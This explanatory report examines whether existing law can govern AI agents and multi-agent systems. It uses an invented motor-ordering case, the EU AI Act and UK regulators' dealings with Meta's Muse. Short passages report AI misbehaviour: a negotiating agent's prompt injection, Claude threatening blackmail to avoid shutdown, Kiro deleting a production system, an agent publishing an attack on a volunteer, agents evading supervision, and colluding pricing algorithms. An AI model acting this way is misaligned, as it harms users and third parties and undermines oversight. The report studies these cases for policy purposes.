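# Can AI governance keep pace with AI agents and multi-agent systems, and what would a lasting policy say?

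## AI agents, multi-agent systems and the policies that apply to them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent asked to reorder printer paper can check the stock, compare suppliers, send the order and pay, whereas a chatbot would draft an email. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that work together or affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Most of the laws and frameworks that govern AI date from before such systems were common. Lawyers, officials and researchers disagree about whether those rules are adequate for these systems, and about what should replace them if not.

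There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. Most definitions share the features listed in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA): an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as software that makes a plan, acts on it, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. Chess engines and self-driving cars also meet this definition. The current policy debate is mostly about agents that run on large language models, because those can attempt almost any task.

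### What an agent adds to a language model

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Most applications add standing instructions, which set the model's role and limits, and memory, which stores information from earlier sessions or outside sources. An agent has both and, according to IMDA, needs three more components. The first is planning, the ability to break a task into steps, which developers usually train into the model. The second is tools, the software through which the agent acts, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service. The third is protocols, shared formats for exchanging messages with tools and other agents.

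When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as new text. The model then produces the next step. Someone can therefore enable the model to move money by connecting it to a payment tool, without changing the model itself.

Connections to tools have spread faster than connections between agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common format for reaching tools. Six, all of them business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, a format for agents to communicate with each other.

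Several companies usually contribute to one agent. Nearly all the agents in the index ran on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most companies selling agents therefore build on a model they did not train, and neither they nor the model's developer has much control over the outside tools an agent uses. Staufer and colleagues found that when a business customer configured an agent on a vendor's platform, neither side could fully see or control what the other had contributed.

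### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal. The two vary separately, so a rule aimed at one can miss the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space, gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent can do very little, yet it may run all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent may have dozens of tools but constantly stop to ask its user what to do.

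IMDA illustrates the combinations of action-space and autonomy with an agent that helps with software. An agent that can list the files on a computer but must ask before opening one has a small action-space and little autonomy. One that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything, has more autonomy but still a small action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a large action-space but little autonomy. One that writes, tests and releases code on its own has a large action-space and a great deal of autonomy.

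Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for direction, then an approver who signs off on consequential steps, and finally an observer who can watch and intervene. A developer can choose any of these levels for the same model with the same tools.

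Autonomy is therefore a design decision, separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the two on different scales and treats capability as evidence about how much autonomy to allow, but not as decisive. However, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, so a policy that capped autonomy at a given level would have no ready-made test for enforcing the cap.

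A deployer has to set an agent's autonomy and its range of actions together. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake, so a more autonomous agent needs a narrower range of actions to operate reliably. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page can run largely unattended, but one that files contracts cannot. They also distinguish approval from reversibility, since a manager's signature changes who authorised a payment but doesn't make the payment easier to undo.

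A product can operate at more than one level. Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at the bottom of the scale and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product between the middle and the top. Business platforms show a similar split between setup and use. A person sets up the agent step by step, but afterwards an incoming email or a database change can trigger it with no one involved.

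### Agents that work together and agents that meet

Developers commonly arrange multiple agents in one of three ways. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent reads stock levels, another drafts an order, and a third checks it against the budget. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent directs specialist agents, calling on them as if they were tools. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another when needed. IMDA suggests that a sequence suits a well-defined task, while a swarm may suit an open-ended one.

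For governance, who runs the agents matters more than how they are arranged. A firm that runs every agent in a system can rewrite their instructions, read all their logs and switch the system off. Reid and colleagues contrast this with two settings that are harder to govern. In one, several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace or platform under agreed rules, and each controls only its own. In the other, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating such agents, uses the term "multi-principal" for systems in which independent parties each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. If two of those agents disagree, no one can overrule both, and if something goes wrong, the record of what happened is split across several companies.

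Checking each agent separately does not show whether they are safe together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people want competition. Two agents may each serve their owner faithfully and still conflict because their owners' interests diverge.

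In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Outward-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs with strict limits. But consumers' own agents had begun to use business services as customers, without approval from any compliance department. In an Anthropic experiment, agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of 100 dollars, and made 186 deals, according to Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, a Swedish news report. One participant ended up with exactly the snowboard that he or she already owned. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes negotiating agents, one of which did well by prompt injection, which means planting text that the other side's model treats as an instruction. It got opposing agents to reveal their private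 negotiating positions.

### The kinds of policy

"Policy" covers documents of very different weight. The table runs from the strongest legal force to the weakest.

| Kind of policy | Who writes it | Who can change it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature; for some details, the executive | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Regulator's rule | An agency, under powers from a statute | The agency, usually after consultation; courts can strike it down | Binds those whom the agency regulates |
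| Technical standard | Expert committees at a standards body | The standards body | None alone; a law or contract can require it or accept it as proof of compliance |
| Code of practice | An industry group, or experts whom a regulator convenes | The same group, sometimes with official approval | At most a commitment by those who sign |
| Voluntary guidance | A ministry, regulator or research body | Its author, at any time | None |
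| An organisation's own policy | Its management | Its management, at any time | None outside; binds staff and contractors through their contracts |

The EU AI Act is the best-known statute written for AI, and the European Commission can change some of its details by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. Statutes can also address AI very briefly. One in California, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The technical standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation's own policy may be as simple as a list of what its agents may do. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, lets its agent reset passwords on its own, requires an engineer's approval before it repairs a failed connection between systems, and does not let it make security changes.

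In practice, the ranking is less clear-cut. A court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care may consider guidance the firm had no duty to follow, and a large customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. The table also omits the law that judges develop case by case, which includes much of the law of contract and negligence. Still, more binding policies tend to be harder to revise. A company can rewrite its own agent policy, which binds no one outside it, in an afternoon, while a statute that binds a whole industry may take years to amend.

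### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Law changes more slowly than the technology it governs, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as a structural feature of legal institutions, not just a failing of particular parliaments. Agents fit the pattern. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and 24 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

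*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy. Most respondents expected AI to advance faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade. One respondent disagreed, citing research that questions this common assumption when laws are technology-neutral, meaning that they regulate a system's function or effect, whatever technique it uses.

Policymakers lack knowledge as well as speed. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control. While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A legislature that could act overnight would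 escape the pacing problem but still not know what to enact while a technology was young. Collingridge's remedies relied less on prediction than on staying able to change course, by keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

The historical record is more encouraging than the strongest form of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control often arrived late and then caught up. For example, millions of polluting cars went on the road before anyone reduced their emissions. Control was easier when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, and harder when the risk depended on how people responded to an innovation or when the technology was a diffuse, loosely defined capability. Agents pose both kinds of risk. An agent that fills a warehouse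 with unwanted stock causes a familiar kind of loss, but there are few precedents outside financial markets for agents from different companies reacting to one another at machine speed.

### A purchasing agent's order

An invented case that resembles real ones can help compare views on these issues. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* warns manufacturers about agents that misread duplicated demand data and place excess orders. Landymore's *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026) reports on an investor whose shopping agent bought him 72 eggs that were not on his list and could find no record of why.

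A manufacturer of ventilation fans buys about 4,000 electric motors a month at €30 each and has set up an agent to order them. The agent runs on another company's model and gets its sales forecasts from a third company's tool. The manufacturer has authorised the agent to place orders without approval as long as each motor costs less than €32, but has set no limit on the total.

One night a fault makes the forecasting tool count the same customer orders repeatedly, and it forecasts a need for 40,000 motors a month. The purchasing agent contacts a supplier, whose sales agent offers a price of €27 a motor in return for a twelve-month commitment with no right to cancel. The purchasing agent accepts, and the manufacturer now has an order for 480,000 motors for nearly €13 million, which is nine times what it usually spends on them in a year and more than it can pay.

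No employee of either firm sees the order until morning. The manufacturer's log shows the forecast and the acceptance, but no reason for agreeing to a full year. The supplier holds its own agent's log. The model company and the tool company each cap their liability at the fees the manufacturer has paid them, a term that Mondaq describes as typical of AI vendors' contracts.

### Four views

Some people think existing general law already covers agents, and would leave such a case to contract, agency and negligence law. Their view is in keeping with *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Others want rules written specifically for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) takes this position, and argues that even the EU AI Act faces serious obstacles because it predates the wide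 use of agents. Supporters of voluntary guidance prefer a text that its authors can revise every few months as practice develops. A fourth group would regulate the companies that develop the most capable models and slow that development to give governance time to catch up.

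## The case that existing general law already covers agents

Most law regulates what people do and what results from it, whatever tool they use. A seller who lies about a product's safety breaks consumer law whether they do it by letter, by telephone or through a chatbot. People who think existing law already covers agents conclude that there is no gap for a new statute to fill, because whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, records an example of this view in *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. At an event in Parliament, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said that using AI does not change a business's legal obligations and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

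Supporters also argue that AI changes too quickly for technology-specific rules. In December 2025 Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services*. A rule about one type of agent could be out of date before it took effect. A duty to treat customers fairly does not need updating when the technology changes, because it does not refer to any technology.

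Many firms agree. They told the DRCF that they would prefer duties to depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has, rather than on whether regulators class it as "agentic". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations also wanted to avoid primary legislation specific to agents. Businesses have an interest in avoiding new statutes, so their preference is weak evidence that the existing ones are adequate. The same organisations also asked for greater clarity about how current rules apply.

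### Contracts between machines

Contract law is the longest-running test of this view, because lawyers began drafting provisions for automated dealing in the 1990s. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for US states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review by an individual. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

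The programs of the time mostly exchanged standard forms, but the definition depends on what a program does, so it also fits a language model that negotiates in prose. The drafters' official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. It adds that AI might one day let such agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

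This is technology-neutral drafting. Utah had already tried the alternative with a 1995 digital signature statute that relied on one technique, public-key cryptography, with licensed firms vouching for each signature. Few people used the system, and Utah repealed the statute in 2006.

Suppose the 1999 Act governed the fan manufacturer's order for 480,000 motors. Under Section 14, the manufacturer could not argue that no contract exists because everyone was asleep. The agent kept to its price limit, the only limit the manufacturer had set, so a court would probably treat its acceptance as the manufacturer's own. The manufacturer could still argue mistake. The Act lets a human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent back out, but it leaves a mistake like this one to the ordinary rules. In most US states, a party that alone was mistaken can escape the contract if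 it did not bear the risk of the mistake and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the deal would be unconscionable.

The outcome could therefore depend on what the supplier had reason to know, even though nobody there knew anything until morning. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. The majority examined the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the winning side's software and found that he had not known of any such mistake or set out to exploit one, so the exchange had no right to cancel. That method suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to the motor supplier, because a language model, rather than a programmer, wrote the offer of €27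 for a twelve-month commitment, and did so during the negotiation.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), deals with unexpected actions more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user "could not reasonably have expected" if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The manufacturer would argue that nobody expects an order at ten times the usual monthly volume. The supplier would answer that a firm that sets no limit should expect large orders. If the supplier had sold to this customer before, its records would have shown how abnormal the order was, and the manufacturer would have the better case. The model law has no force until a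 legislature enacts it.

The two agents made a contract under a 1999 definition that still applies, and a court would use the much older law of mistake to decide whether to undo it. The two firms cannot tell in advance from these rules which of them will bear a loss that could reach nearly €13 million.

The difficulty in *Quoine* is general. Existing law is easier to apply to agents when it depends on what happened and who set it in motion than when it depends on what somebody knew, believed or intended. English law once had this trouble with deception, because the prevailing opinion was that nobody could deceive a machine. The Fraud Act 2006 removed the problem with a single subsection, under which a person can make a false representation to a device "with or without human intervention". The subsection names no particular technology and is a good example of the rare, modest and general legal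 change that *Law Proofing the Future* recommends.

US law on hacking may need a similar repair. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not extend that far. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to make those who build or run agents liable when the agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Someone who favors relying on general law could accept such an amendment, but would have to concede that the law had a gap.

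### One design, many legal duties

Regulation is a harder test than contract, because many statutes can apply to the same agent at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU laws that an agent's provider has to consider. The EU AI Act does not define "agent", an omission the paper describes as deliberate. The Act defines an AI system by function, as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and every agent meets that definition.

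The paper sorts agents into nine kinds: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance. Most have the same design, so the legal duties that apply depend on the field they work in, the external actions they take and whose rights those actions affect.

| What the agent does | EU law that this triggers |
|---|---|
| Answers customers and processes refunds | AI Act duty to disclose that the customer is dealing with an AI; General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
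| Screens and ranks job applicants | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems; GDPR limits on automated decisions |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems |
| Gives investment advice | MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services |
| Writes code that goes into a digital product | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Publishes posts on an online platform | Digital Services Act; AI Act duty to mark synthetic content |
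| Suggests diagnoses from patient records | Medical device law, and through it the AI Act's high-risk requirements; GDPR rules on health data |

The same software can therefore face very different rules. The AI Act requires little more than disclosure if it summarises meetings, but its provider must meet the full set of high-risk requirements if it ranks job applicants. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, since they cannot tell from its internal design which laws apply.

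By this method, the motor-buying agent would trigger very little regulation. It doesn't rank people, handles hardly any personal data and works in none of the high-risk fields, so contract law would have to cover the €13 million order almost alone.

The mapping supports the claim that existing law covers agents, but it also shows that providers may struggle to meet some of the requirements. For cybersecurity, limits on an agent's permissions have to be enforced outside the language model, where prompt injection cannot change them. An agent that sorts email, for example, needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Human oversight may be difficult because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can teach an agent to evade supervision. Transparency becomes difficult when an action passes through several companies before it affects anyone.

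The most serious problem is that agents which store memories and adjust to feedback may behave differently months after their providers assessed them. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment, but it is hard to distinguish such a modification from expected adaptation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

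Supporters of existing law can fairly respond that the law is then doing its job, because it keeps products that no one can vouch for out of hiring and healthcare. That answer is less persuasive when a provider wants to comply but cannot find out how. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and most of the technical standards that would spell out the AI Act's requirements in detail were still confidential drafts. Companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms also cannot predict what their customers will do with them. They can either exclude uses such as recruitment and credit, through contracts and technical limits, or design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. The Act is also awkward evidence that general law already covers agents, because it was written specifically for AI, and supporters of agent-specific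 rules argue that it fits agents poorly.

### Meta's Muse in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it relies more heavily on general law. In February 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators to take steps including publishing guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that a single shopping assistant can fall under all four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the competition and consumer authority (CMA), the financial regulator (FCA), the data protection authority (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The CMA issued guidance on agents on 9 March.

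On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The regulators welcomed these agents but warned that they may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They asked businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act, how to disclose commercial interests behind its recommendations, and how consumers can put mistakes right.

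The DRCF (2026) members wrote to ministers on 16 November that they expected firms to approach regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against them, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

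Eight days later Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK. Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times since its US launch in September, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Each authority had asked Meta for something different.

In a statement on launch day, the CMA (2026) said that it had engaged with Meta over "the past several weeks", since learning of Meta's plans, and that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers as a result. Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 already writes a closely similar duty into contracts for services, so the CMA secured a clear statement of existing law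 more than a new protection. The terms still warn that Muse may be inaccurate or fail to complete an action as intended. After the launch, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that the authority now needed "to examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice", as LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports. The agreed changes therefore covered Muse's terms, and the CMA had yet to examine its behaviour.

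The FCA relied on licensing, and set out its expectations on launch day in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). A company cannot avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, and its agent may need authorisation if it provides payment services, credit broking or financial advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. In the US, Muse can read a user's bank balances, investments and mortgage details. The UK version cannot, and Meta told reporters that it would connect Muse to UK banks only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences, as Cyprus Mail reports. The prospect of needing a licence seems to have kept this function out of the UK without a new rule.

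The FCA also asked to test the product jointly before launch, but Meta declined, according to Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation (Stenlund, 2026, *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*). The test would have used the FCA's sandbox, a supervised trial with real customers. Such trials usually take weeks or months to plan, and Meta had told the FCA about the launch only in October, according to Media Drum World.

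Days earlier, another agent had used the sandbox to buy nine pizzas from Papa John's, paying through a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank. The mandate capped each payment and the monthly total. The fan manufacturer had forgotten to set a limit like the monthly cap. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such cap built in, although Meta says Muse asks for approval before completing a purchase.

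According to the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that officials can examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. Before the launch, the ICO had also reminded Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public matters because an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads messages from people who have never used it.

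These results took weeks, but formal enforcement is slower. The CMA opened eight cases about online pricing in November 2025 and announced fines in three of them in October 2026, after the companies settled, according to BCLP's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026). Even so, the CMA's power in such cases to fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover gives firms a reason to take informal requests seriously.

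### Law on paper and law in use

The main objection to relying on existing law is that it can apply on paper and still fail in practice. Some of the best evidence for this comes from regulators. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the DRCF said in April 2026 that the challenges of agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. Writing for the ICO on the day Muse launched, Malcolm acknowledged in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that consumer agents raise "some novel questions about how the law applies". The ICO's guidance is due in spring 2027, months after Muse reached the public.

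Shoppers face uncertainty too. The CMA's guidance makes a retailer responsible for its own agent, even if another company built it, but does not directly settle who pays when a shopper's agent misreads the shopper's instructions. Media Drum World reports that, according to the consumer group Which?, it is not yet known whether the usual protections for card purchases would apply to purchases through an AI platform. GALA's *Notebook From Paris* (2026) recounts a panellist's remark at an OECD forum on consumer policy that "new consumer rights are worth little if they cannot be enforced". The same is true of existing rights and of any new statute about agents.

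Supporters reply that doubts about what a law means are normal, and that regulators can resolve them through guidance and supervision without waiting for a legislature. Rathi told MPs in October 2026 that the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Without needing a new Act of Parliament, the FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice drawn from firms' tests, and has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

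The Muse case supports that reply, but only for firms with good reason to cooperate. Meta is large and easy to find, and its UK partners include Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet. It also has other dealings with the same authorities. On 30 October, the day of the joint statement, the CMA (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether Meta's terms unfairly harm news publishers. Yet even Meta refused the one test that would have shown the FCA how the agent behaved before launch. A small foreign developer might not tell regulators anything. The CMA expects similar products in the coming months, and several weeks of negotiation over each would soon strain its staff. The episode also did not test how regulators would handle harm that arises between agents from different companies.

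Supervision also has to continue after launch, because legal duties that depend on what an agent does change whenever it starts doing something new. For example, an assistant that explains a household's spending may later start recommending loans, and its provider may then need authorisation as a credit broker, even though the product's name and general purpose are the same. General law covers the new function without amendment, but someone has to notice the update. The Legal 500 advises businesses that use another company's agent to require, by contract, advance notice or approval of any update that adds a type of data, connects a new service or removes a confirmation step.

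However, regulators cannot extend their own powers by reinterpreting existing rules. Financial tools that give general information rather than a personal recommendation currently fall outside the FCA's remit. Rathi told MPs that this boundary may eventually have to move as people turn to AI for advice, and that the decision was for Parliament and society, not the FCA alone.

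## The case that agents need rules written for them

Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue for agent-specific rules, accept that the EU AI Act applies to agents but think it suits them badly. The Act borrows its method from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this approach rests on three assumptions that fit agents poorly.

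The Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, but what an agent can do depends on tools and permissions that a customer may add later. The Act also assumes that the system's risks stay roughly the same over time and that each company involved has a defined role. However, the makers of the outside tools an agent uses may be neither providers nor deployers.

An experiment by Anthropic illustrates the problem with assuming that an agent's risks are stable. In 2025 the company had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers and responded to employees' requests, but it lost money, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters,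 the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Newer models may well run a better shop, but a test at Anthropic would still have been a poor guide to how the system would do at the Journal, because different people were trying to talk the agent into things.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply to an agent only if it counts as a high-risk system. Under Article 6, a system can qualify by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also qualify through a use listed in Annex III, whose eight headings include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

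For the Annex III route, the provider starts with the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If Annex III lists that purpose, the system is high-risk unless an exemption applies, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The provider makes this assessment itself before release, and national authorities supervise it. A high-risk system must then meet requirements in areas such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight.

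This works for a program that ranks CVs, because its seller knows what it is for, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. Suppose a company sells an agent that "handles your office inbox", and a customer tells it to clear a backlog. The inbox contains job applications, so the agent ranks them and sends rejections to the weakest candidates. The provider never mentioned recruitment and the customer never asked for it, but an AI system has screened job applicants, which is a listed use.

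The Act partly deals with this. A customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But that rule depends on somebody having decided to change the purpose, and here the agent chose the step itself.

Some uses are hard to classify even when everyone knows what the system is doing. An agent that trains a company's staff on the job may or may not count as vocational training under Annex III. One that analyses leases may come close to evaluating evidence for a court if it is used during a lawsuit. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite an expert-led study that could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of the 106 AI uses it examined. That study dates from March 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so it may overstate the uncertainty that remains.

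### What the draft guidelines would change

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would largely prevent providers from keeping an agent out of the high-risk class simply by describing it as meant for something else. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

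The table applies the draft to some invented products.

| The product | Likely class |
|---|---|
| An agent for "any office task", with no exclusions | High-risk |
| The same agent, with terms that exclude recruitment and an advert that shows it ranking CVs | High-risk |
| The same agent, with all materials clearly excluding recruitment and every other listed use | Not high-risk |
| An agent that ranks applicants, with a manager approving each decision | High-risk |
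| Five linked agents that each do one step of ranking applicants | High-risk, as a single system |
| An agent that buys motors for a factory | Not high-risk |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It adds that many providers may find this hard to rebut because they name human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

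Under the draft, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human approval step, because human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose. Nor can it avoid the class by splitting a recruitment agent into several harmless-looking ones, because the European Commission would treat linked agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Treating linked agents as one system would not obviously help with independently owned agents that meet on the open internet, since they may have no common purpose and no single provider to assess them.

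The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The company expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

Even if the final text is identical, classification will depend mainly on what the provider wrote before release. The list of uses in Annex III is also exhaustive, so an agent outside it is not high-risk by that route, no matter how autonomous it is or how many actions it can take.

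The same limit applies to the incidents that critics of the Act cite. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. It also describes an agent that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Neither general coding nor contributing to a software project is a listed use, so the Act's oversight requirements would probably not have covered either agent, even if those requirements had suited agents well.

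The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by delegated act. However, most entries describe a field of use, such as hiring or border control, while the danger in these two cases came from permission to delete a live system and to publish without approval.

### Accuracy when there is no right answer

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. This requirement suits image-recognition software, because a tester can run the software on labelled pictures and count the errors.

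The accuracy requirement suits an agent less well when the task has no correct answer to compare the agent's output with. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. No allocation is unambiguously correct. The consistency requirement adds little, because in practice testers measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

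Parts of the job do have right answers. A council could count how often the agent helped ineligible people or lost an application, and the provider could declare those error rates under Article 15. But those rates would not show whether the agent was right to put a family with young children ahead of a disabled man living alone.

Accuracy also measures results, but an agent can pursue the right result by unacceptable means. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It found emails about a plan to shut it down and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless the company cancelled the plan. A score for how well Claude advanced its goal would not have shown that the threat was wrong.

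Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most useful of Article 15's requirements for agents. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. That wording could cover failures among several agents, but the Act's examples, backup systems and fail-safe plans, are much narrower. A backup would not have helped when adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins, because nothing had broken down.

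Article 9 is a better match for such problems because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. However, it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by supplying technical information. A company that sells pricing software may be unable to eliminate through design the way its software reacts to a rival's.

### Stopping an agent that has already acted

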